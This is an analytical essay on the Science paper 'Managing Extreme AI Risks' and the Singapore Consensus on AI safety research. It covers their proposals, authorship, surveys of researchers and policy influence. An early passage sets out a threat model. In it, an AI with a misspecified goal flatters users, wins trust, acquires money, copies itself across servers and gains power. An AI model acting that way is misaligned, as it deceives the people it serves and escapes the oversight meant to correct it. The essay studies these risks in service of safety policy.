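The *Science* article begins by reporting that, each year, spending on training the best models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. Multiplied together, these figures imply that the effective computing power behind the best models was growing about tenfold a year. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to take seriously that AI could outperform people across many critical fields within this decade or the next, though they did not claim to know when it would happen.

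Companies were also trying to build autonomous systems, which pursue goals and act in the world. Such a system could acquire a goal that its developers never intended. The rewards used in training usually capture only part of what developers want, so a chatbot rewarded for pleasing its users may learn to flatter them. Training data also cannot cover every situation, so a system that behaved well in training may pursue something else in an unfamiliar one. A capable system with a bad goal could then win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself across servers, as computer worms do. It could also gain influence without scheming, because companies and armies under competitive pressure could let it make decisions to save the cost of human checking. At worst, according to "Managing Extreme AI Risks", the result could be human extinction.

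The argument is weakest where it moves from an AI system having a bad goal to that system gaining power. "Managing Extreme AI Risks" says that people would struggle to intervene if a system pursued these strategies "with sufficient skill", but it does not estimate how likely that is. Instead, it argues that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. That is convincing for inexpensive measures, such as a register of the largest models. But halting a company's main product could cost billions, and a government would reasonably want some idea of the probability first.

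### What the authors asked for

Both versions of "Managing Extreme AI Risks" ask major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper cites an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety, but it doesn't explain why the share should be a third rather than a fifth. It also defines safety research loosely, including work on making models honest and robust. A company that already spends heavily on stopping its chatbot from inventing facts could count that work and report that it had nearly complied.

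A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence and falsifiable claims, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and medical device companies already write them. Under the proposal, an AI developer would identify the hazards, describe its precautions and show that the system will not cross certain red lines. Regulators would set the acceptable level of risk and employ experts to check the argument. "Managing Extreme AI Risks" puts the burden on developers because tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. A model that fails to write working malware in one test may succeed after a different prompt or a little more training.

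The same difficulty makes a good safety case very hard to write. Bengio and colleagues call rigorous risk assessment for frontier systems (the most capable ones) an open challenge. A strict regulator might therefore have to reject every case for a sufficiently capable model, which would amount to a moratorium, while a lenient one would treat the cases as a formality. Bengio and colleagues would probably accept the moratorium, since they want governments to be able to halt development until protections are ready. But an official who took "safety case" to mean routine engineering practice might not realise that she had agreed to a possible moratorium.

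"Managing Extreme AI Risks" also calls for requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches a capability milestone and relax if progress slows. This is a good way around disagreement about timing. A minister who thinks dangerous AI is thirty years away can vote for a rule she doesn't expect to apply until then. However, somebody has to notice that a model has reached the milestone, and the paper describes existing tests as spot-checks. It therefore proposes a large safety margin, so that the rule applies well before the danger arrives.

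For exceptionally capable future systems, "Managing Extreme AI Risks" says governments "must be prepared to license their development", restrict their autonomy, halt work on them and require security that can withstand a hostile state's hackers. In the meantime, it says companies should publish if-then commitments, which are promises to take specific precautions if a model shows a red-line capability. For example, a company might promise that if a model can copy itself to other computers, the company will stop training until it has secured its servers.

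All of this needs regulators with money and expertise. The University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion.

### A paper that people signed

*Managing Extreme AI Risks* lists Bengio and Hinton first, whereas *Foundational Challenges* lists first the PhD student who led it. The last two names, Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, are the two marked for equal contribution. They were also the two people the press release offered for interviews, so they probably did much of the organising.

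The University of Oxford relied heavily on the authors' reputations to promote the paper. It introduced Hinton as the world's most-cited computer scientist, Andrew Yao as China's first winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) and Stuart Russell as a co-author of the standard AI textbook. It also described all 25 as leading AI scientists, although Yuval Noah Harari is a historian and Daniel Kahneman was a psychologist with a Nobel prize in economics. Hinton's citations are much better evidence that he understands neural networks than that he knows how a government should license them.

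Russell told TIME that the group wanted to offer clear thinking "reasonably free of influence from vested interests". No author listed an AI company as an affiliation, but in *Science* several declared ties to the industry. Jeff Clune advised Google DeepMind, Anca Dragan had joined it after the group wrote the manuscript, and three others had founded or ran technology companies. Such ties would mostly give them a reason to favour lighter regulation, so the ties do little to discredit the paper's call for strict rules.

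TIME at first described the preprint as an open letter, then corrected the story to say "It is a paper, not an open letter." The corrected story still calls Russell a co-author of "the letter" and says that another author, Pieter Abbeel, "signed" it. The confusion is understandable, since Russell himself called the document a statement. TIME's reporter also noted that its recommendations did not break new ground, so the main news was who supported them.

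Abbeel, a Berkeley professor who had co-founded a robotics company, had not signed the earlier open letters about AI risk. He told TIME that the cautiously optimistic tone of this text suited him better. The wording therefore helped bring in at least one co-author, and a more alarming draft might have lost others.

Kahneman died in March 2024, before the *Science* article appeared. People involved in the paper said in online discussions that he had approved the manuscript after peer review, when only editorial changes remained. One of them recalled, without being certain, that the other authors had no further round of approval either. If so, listing Kahneman was reasonable, since he had approved as much of the text as his co-authors had, but readers can't assume that all 25 approved the exact published wording.

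### Does licensing favour large companies?

When the preprint came out, some developers and commentators objected that only large companies could afford the work needed to obtain a licence. Bengio told TIME that this was a "completely false argument", because licensing would burden only the companies building the largest and most capable models. He was more worried that companies would weaken the legislation. Russell called the objection "utter nonsense on stilts" and said that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies, yet tens of thousands of cafes and restaurants open every year.

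Bengio's reply works for a small company that builds small models, but less well for a newcomer that wants to build a frontier model. Even so, a newcomer with the money for a billion-dollar supercomputer can probably afford lawyers. Russell's comparison is weaker, because a cafe owner can find out what the health inspector will check, but nobody can yet give an AI developer such a list.

The more serious danger is that large companies would write the standards. Bengio and colleagues propose that regulators use the best companies' if-then commitments as one input to rules for everyone. That could raise standards quickly, but it would also give the leading developers a head start in complying and some influence over what their rivals must do. The paper also calls for independent scrutiny of the commitments, but this would reduce the problem only if reviewers can reject a company's approach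 as well as check that the company follows it.

### Whose consensus?

The preprint's abstract describes the work as a "short consensus paper", and Oxford's press release called it an "expert consensus paper". The abstract in the authors' own copy of the *Science* article also uses the phrase "short consensus paper", a few lines after acknowledging "a lack of consensus" about how the risks arise and how to manage them. The published abstract omits the phrase but still acknowledges a lack of consensus about how to manage the risks. The two statements are compatible only if "consensus paper" refers to agreement among the authors, which any co-authored paper is supposed to have.

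TIME described the recommendations more precisely, as the consensus among AI policy researchers *who were concerned about extreme risks*, and said that they closely matched the most popular policies in a survey from that May. This was probably the survey in *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), which was sent to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of the 51 who replied, 98 per cent agreed that leading AI companies should assess risks before deployment and let third parties audit their models.

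That survey gives the number of people who did not reply (41), but the *Science* article's author list does not show how many people declined. Anyone who did may have disagreed, disliked the wording or lacked the time. Abbeel's absence from the earlier letters is informative only because a journalist asked him about it.

Larger surveys of AI researchers give a better idea of what the field thinks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who had published at leading venues. The survey finished on the day the *Science* paper's preprint came out, so the preprint can hardly have influenced the answers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who had posted AI papers online, and began contacting them a month after the *Science* article was published. The Association for the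 Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) polled its community for a report on the future of AI research. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) mostly emailed authors from one large conference.

| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 1,329 of 2,778 participants | Priority that society should give AI safety research, compared with now | 70% said more |
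| O'Donovan and colleagues | 3,718 of 4,260 participants | The "one thing" that worries them most about AI | 3% named existential risk |
| AAAI | Part of a sample of 475 | Ways to tackle AI safety | 72% chose technical research, 61% regulation |
| Field | Up to 111 participants | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |

The 70 per cent and the 3 per cent are compatible, since the same person could easily give both answers. The median participant in the survey by Grace and colleagues put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent. Somebody with that view might well want more safety research and still worry most about misinformation. The 3 per cent also does not measure support for the *Science* article, which covers crime and other malicious use as well, the most common worry in the survey by O'Donovan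 and colleagues at 11 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4 per cent. Still, loss of control is much more prominent in the article than in most researchers' worries.

Survey results depend heavily on how questions are worded, so an advocate on either side could claim a "consensus" by choosing which questions to cite. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. Grace and colleagues found that 55 per cent of researchers attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Slightly more researchers preferred faster AI progress (39 per cent) than slower (35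 per cent).

The surveys also have a non-response problem. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 people in the analysis were 4.3 per cent of the 99,516 invited. Field received replies from about 10 per cent of 1,090 people, recruited most of the safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship, and acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more likely to answer. Judging by the percentages AAAI gives for ethics and safety, only about 160 of its 475 respondents answered those questions. Russell, who co-wrote the *Science* article, also co-chaired AAAI's chapter on ethics and safety, and Brauner, another co-author, is a senior author of the survey by Grace and colleagues.

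Even so, the evidence that AI researchers want more safety research is fairly strong, since the surveys by Grace and colleagues and AAAI both found large majorities in favour of it. There is also some support for regulation in general, though less. But people can hold either view without supporting safety cases, licensing or spending a third of a budget on safety. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that most of AAAI's respondents either opposed a halt to research on human-level AI or thought it unenforceable. *Managing Extreme AI Risks* proposes only the power to halt exceptionally dangerous systems, which is narrower, but AI researchers might still not support it.

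O'Donovan and colleagues argue more broadly that a few powerful voices, including prominent scientists, dominate the debate about AI, and that policymakers should work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Bengio and colleagues had already rejected that choice, arguing that present and future harms often have similar causes and remedies. Incident reporting, for example, would help with both, but regulators would still have to divide their time between tasks such as testing whether a model can copy itself and testing whether it discriminates against job applicants.

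### Citations, timing and influence

In May 2026, the Hebrew University's page for the *Science* article showed 232 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature. This is evidence of academic attention but not of any effect on policy. Field cites the article to show that prominent researchers are worried, as do Grace and colleagues. Field mentions Hinton's Nobel prize and Bengio's Turing Award in the same sentence.

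Several of the paper's demands now have counterparts in law or company policy, but the dates offer little evidence that the paper influenced them. Anthropic published an if-then policy in September 2023, a month before the preprint. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. This was one day after the *Science* article appeared, so officials must have negotiated most of the promise earlier. The preprint could have contributed to it, but Anthropic's policy could have too.

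The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and presumes such risks when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold resembles the automatic trigger that "Managing Extreme AI Risks" called for, though it relies mainly on computing power as a stand-in for capability. Negotiations on the law were already well advanced when the preprint came out. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, asks developers of these models to explain in writing why the risks are acceptable, which is close to a safety case. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to report serious incidents and protects whistleblowers, two measures the paper had also called for.

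The closest early counterpart to licensing was in China, where rules for public chatbots took effect in August 2023. Providers of many such services must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules mostly concern content and apply to public services, whereas "Managing Extreme AI Risks" called for governments to be ready to license development itself. On budgets, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, days before the *Science* article appeared.

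The demand for a third of research budgets would be the easiest to trace. A law or company policy with that figure would be strong evidence of influence from Bengio and colleagues, while a law on incident reporting could have many origins. Russell told TIME that governments were asking the AI community what to do and that the paper was an answer. If so, its most likely effect was to make existing ideas safer for officials to adopt, which is hard to detect afterwards. Some of the authors also advised governments in person. Bengio chaired the international scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, so an official could have adopted one of these ideas after hearing it from him, without reading the article in *Science*.

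## The Singapore Consensus (2025 and 2026): priorities agreed at government-hosted meetings

The Singapore Consensus started with a government, whereas Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors wrote the *Science* paper themselves and then had to interest governments in it. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the third in the series that began at Bletchley, the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark told Euronews (2025) that Paris "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". In April, Singapore held a conference for more than 100 researchers and officials.

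Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI) says on its page *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) that the organisers managed to "identify and demonstrate consensus". Organisers who want to demonstrate agreement have less reason to look for disagreement, so how they arrived at the text matters.

### How the organisers wrote it

A committee of eight academics prepared the consultation draft of *The Singapore Consensus* (2025). Its members were Yoshua Bengio, Tegan Maharaj, Luke Ong, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Max Tegmark, Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang. They built the draft from the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley to survey the evidence, and from 13 other sources, including research plans from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The list of sources also includes *Foundational Challenges*, cited as "Anwar", and the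 *Science* paper, cited as "Bengio-A".

The organisers sent the draft to everyone attending. Participants from 11 countries discussed it on 26 April and also commented in writing. After several rounds of revision to bring out "points of broad consensus", the organisers published it on 8 May.

That was 12 days after the meeting, long enough to improve the wording but not to settle a serious scientific dispute. The quickest way to deal with an objection to a sentence is to cut or soften it, and a reader of the final text cannot tell where that happened.

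The contributors spoke for themselves, so their names on the list do not commit their employers to anything. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of government AI institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. Nobody on the list gave a US federal agency as an affiliation, although Euronews reported that "leaders from 11 countries, including the US, China, and the EU" attended, which sounds like a treaty negotiation.

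### From three research areas to four

| Research area | Main question | Place in the two editions |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | How likely and how severe are the harms? | Both |
| Development | How can developers specify, build and verify a trustworthy system? | Both |
| Control | How can people monitor a system in use and intervene? | Both |
| Societal resilience | How can society prepare for misuse and failures? | Part of control in 2025, separate in 2026 |

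The second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange*, a page from the Singaporean agency that helped run both meetings, explains that AI had changed significantly in a year. Societal resilience became a separate area because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. The 2026 edition also marks some priorities as critical, including the misuse of AI in cyber attacks and the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

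A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles for managing their risks, such as traceable identity, auditability and human oversight. It draws on the practices of leading developers and on rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. The report acknowledges that some principles are much better established than others, and that multi-agent systems are still a research problem. The experiments on teams of Claude agents support the second point. Developers supplied much of the material on good practice, and they have an obvious interest in having their existing practices become the standard.

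The 2026 contributors included staff from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, none of which had staff on the 2025 list. The 2025 contributors included researchers from the big American developers, but the Chinese contributors that year came mostly from universities and research institutes. The second edition is therefore better evidence that commercial rivals can agree.

### What rivals could agree to

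The organisers made agreement easier by leaving out most of the disputed topics. The 2025 text covers only technical research to make AI more trustworthy, and excludes research on policy. It proposes nothing like the licensing or the one-third budget share that the *Science* paper called for. The writers included a glossary because researchers use the same words in incompatible ways, but they did not claim that their definitions were better than anyone else's.

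*The Singapore Consensus* also concentrates on "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that a developer would want its competitors to have. Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but share safety information, because a crash frightens passengers away from both. The paper suggests that AI developers could similarly share risk thresholds, evaluations and some verification methods. If one company found a better way to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, it would lose little by telling the others and could benefit if they avoided a disaster.

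This is a sensible basis for cooperation, but the aviation comparison leaves out regulators, who can ground either company's aircraft and so give both a strong reason to share. Some safety research is also commercially sensitive. For example, a detailed test of a model's hacking ability shows a competitor how good the model is at programming.

A narrow text is also weaker evidence of agreement. Hardly anyone in AI would object to more research on measuring risk, so their support for it is little guide to how they would vote on a rule. The parts that a company might have preferred to leave out are more informative. In 2025, contributors from the leading developers put their names to an admission that the science of trustworthy AI "does not fully cover all risks". The 2026 text used stronger wording, stating that the science does not adequately cover some severe risks.

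The second edition also moved closer to policy. It still excludes policy research, but it groups the technical priorities under seven headings familiar to government ministries, including child safety and consumer protection. It states that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. It does not specify which incentives, and doing so might have reduced the number of contributors.

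### Continuity, or a small circle?

Six of the eight members of the 2025 committee had co-written the *Science* paper: Bengio, Maharaj, Russell, Song, Xue and Zhang. In 2026 the committee grew to 14 and included a seventh *Science* co-author, Andrew Yao. Of the 105 or so other people named in the 2025 edition, only Jeff Clune and Sören Mindermann had co-written the *Science* paper, and Mindermann was one of the five writing coordinators. So the *Science* co-authors had a say over the draft far out of proportion to their numbers at the conference.

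These may simply be the people any government would invite. They are senior, come from both China and the West, and know the earlier papers because they wrote some of them. The committee also became more varied. Five of its six new members in 2026 had not worked on the *Science* paper, including Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab.

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton gave reasons for a less flattering explanation before either meeting took place. In an abstract on the website of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, they argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", with its own ways of producing knowledge. The groups share an interest in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), the distant future and threats to human survival.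 Ahmed and colleagues studied four places where this community forms its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. Its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so they can influence a debate from all of these at once.

In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that the AI safety community was not very big in 2022 but was very well funded. It had its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations, and its members often built on each other's forum posts without peer review. An official who received a think tank's briefing, a poll and a research paper with the same conclusion could easily mistake them for agreement among independent bodies, when the same foundation might have paid for all three.

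Transformer, which is closer to the field, makes a similar case in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. One funder, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, and many researchers in London and the San Francisco area share offices, friends and partners. Transformer warns that people in such a setting can mistake groupthink for truth. It also discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

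Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, quotes Ahmed and colleagues but thinks the community is too varied to dismiss as insular, because it includes people from many countries and disciplines, and some who build AI and could lose money from strict regulation. The last point is a good one, since people who agree against their own interests are more persuasive. The geographical point is weaker. Frazier notes that effective altruism has chapters around the world, but members of a single movement can read the same books wherever they live.

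Later work gives some support to both sides. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that AI safety has broadened in response to such criticism, and gives technical AI governance as an example. But *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, finds that AI safety and AI ethics researchers still work separately. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports that, in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, audit or test of its central claim. The sample was very small and only one person coded it, but the result is worrying because independent checks are how an outsider could tell whether a circle of researchers is well informed or mistaken.

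I think the Singapore Consensus only partly fits Ahmed's description. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, had at least seven people on the 2026 list, including Tegmark. But Song, Yao and Zhang were well-known computer scientists before AI safety was a recognised field, and it is hard to count Huawei and Meta staff as part of a movement to slow AI down.

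The overlap matters most for what the first draft left out, because participants at a one-day meeting can object to a sentence much more easily than they can propose a different structure. The committee's draft went beyond extreme risks, since the 2025 edition also covers misinformation, privacy and effects on jobs. Still, the similar views in the *Science* paper and the Consensus do not come from two separate groups of experts.

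### How it compares with the IPCC

The usual model for scientific advice to governments is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. The account of the IPCC below comes from Bommasani.

| | IPCC | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses among them for expertise and balance | A committee and conference participants, with no published selection criteria |
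| Review | Several rounds of outside review; governments edit the summary line by line, but scientists can veto changes | Participants comment on the draft |
| Uncertainty | Standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods | No standard terms in the account of the process |
| Dissent | Reports can describe rival interpretations and attach dissenting comments | No stated procedure |

Some of these differences are reasonable. The IPCC has produced six main reports in 37 years, and a list of AI research priorities would be useless if it took as long as one of those reports. A likelihood scale also adds little to a recommendation to study a problem.

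The 2026 Singapore Consensus makes predictions as well as recommendations. It warns that a major biological attack using AI may be possible within months or years. One reader could take "may" to mean a 2 per cent chance and another a 50 per cent chance, and they would plan very differently. The IPCC uses standard terms for probability to prevent this confusion.

The lack of recorded dissent is the more serious weakness. If 90 contributors supported a priority and ten thought it a waste of money, a funder would want to know who the ten were and why they disagreed. Publishing the comments on the draft, with the participants' permission, would take little effort and make the agreement on the remaining points more believable.

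The IPCC's approach has a drawback too. As Bommasani acknowledges, critics say that seeking consensus leads IPCC authors to focus on expected outcomes and play down extreme ones. In AI, experts disagree most about the extreme risks, so a stricter process in Singapore might have removed loss of control from the list altogether. Policymakers need to hear about a serious possibility even when experts disagree about it.

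### Bommasani's case for NeurIPS

Bommasani separates producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it. Researchers already produce a great deal of evidence, and he considers the International AI Safety Report the best example of synthesis. He argues that nobody forms such a consensus for AI policy, not even the groups behind many-author papers. The organisers of such papers choose who takes part, and other scientists cannot easily join. The same is true of the Singapore Consensus, which he does not discuss.

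He proposes NeurIPS because it attracts researchers from every part of AI, is well regarded by outsiders, and already has an online reviewing system that could let people take part without travelling. He considers the government summits too political, and other AI conferences narrower or less prestigious. NeurIPS could begin cheaply, with a year-round working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after.

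Bommasani also suggests questions to start with. For example, the EU's AI Act requires some developers to evaluate their models with tools "reflecting the state of the art", but scientists have not agreed which evaluations qualify. The Singapore text calls for better evaluations but does not specify which existing ones are good enough, so it would not help a regulator apply this requirement. An answer from NeurIPS would be more useful because it would identify which evaluations qualify, but this would also make it much harder to agree on.

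Bommasani defends a role for NeurIPS in policy against researchers who would say it should stick to science. He says it already accepts papers on policy, has often widened its scope, and could limit itself to questions that depend on scientific expertise, such as whether a test measures what it is supposed to. To those who would say that AI researchers disagree too much, he answers that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and that people who disagree about the risks can still agree on better measurement or on how to reduce their uncertainty. The Singapore meetings support him on this point, because participants found common ground of that kind.

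Bommasani is less convincing about money. NeurIPS depends heavily on funding from AI companies, and he thinks it could manage this conflict of interest much as it does when assigning reviewers to papers. But a reviewer with a conflict can pass the paper to someone else. If NeurIPS decided which safety tests were valid, the decision would affect all its largest sponsors at once.

### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

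The Singapore organisers present the Consensus as a companion to the International AI Safety Report, which describes the evidence, while the Consensus recommends research priorities. The first edition of the Consensus describes the report as backed by 33 governments, but this figure probably includes the three international bodies that nominated panel members.

Support for the report has since slipped. The *Second Key Update* (International AI Safety Report, 2025) listed representatives of 30 countries on its advisory panel in November 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), published in February, listed 29. Britain and China backed the new edition, but the United States, which had supported the first, declined to. This is a serious loss because many of the leading developers are American.

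A government could back the report without endorsing every finding. The panel gave only technical advice, and the experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. This independence protects the writers from political pressure, but it also means a government can back the report without acting on it.

The United Nations now has its own scientific panel on AI, which Bommasani wrote too early to assess. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and has confirmed its 40 members. Aletihad (2026) reports that the panel aims to do for AI what the IPCC does for climate policy. It could reach a wider audience than the Singapore Consensus can. In July 2026 the UN held a dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, which Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states.

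### Who has used the Consensus

The clearest support for the Consensus comes from the government that hosted it. *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's AI website, calls it "a practical, shared research agenda", but IMDA officials wrote the article, and hosting it does not mean that the OECD has adopted the agenda. On the page *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Singapore's safety institute lists related work, including a test with its Korean counterpart of whether AI agents leak private data. The test fits the priorities well, though the institute does not say that they prompted it. A grant call or technical standard that cited the Consensus as the reason for its choice of topic would be a stronger sign of influence.

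In September 2026 Tan Kiat How, a minister in Singapore's digital ministry, said that countries with different regulations could still find common ground on evaluation and incident reporting, as Lee (2026) reported in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*. This is close to the Consensus's argument about mutual interest. Two days later the foreign minister proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, according to Garekar (2026) in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. That proposal is more ambitious than anything in the Consensus.

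At a virtual leaders' meeting in October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed a smaller step, an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that he argued countries and companies should learn from each other's serious failures. Shared incident reporting is a recurring priority in the 2026 edition, but the *Science* paper had recommended it two years earlier. Wong could have taken the idea from either document or from aviation.
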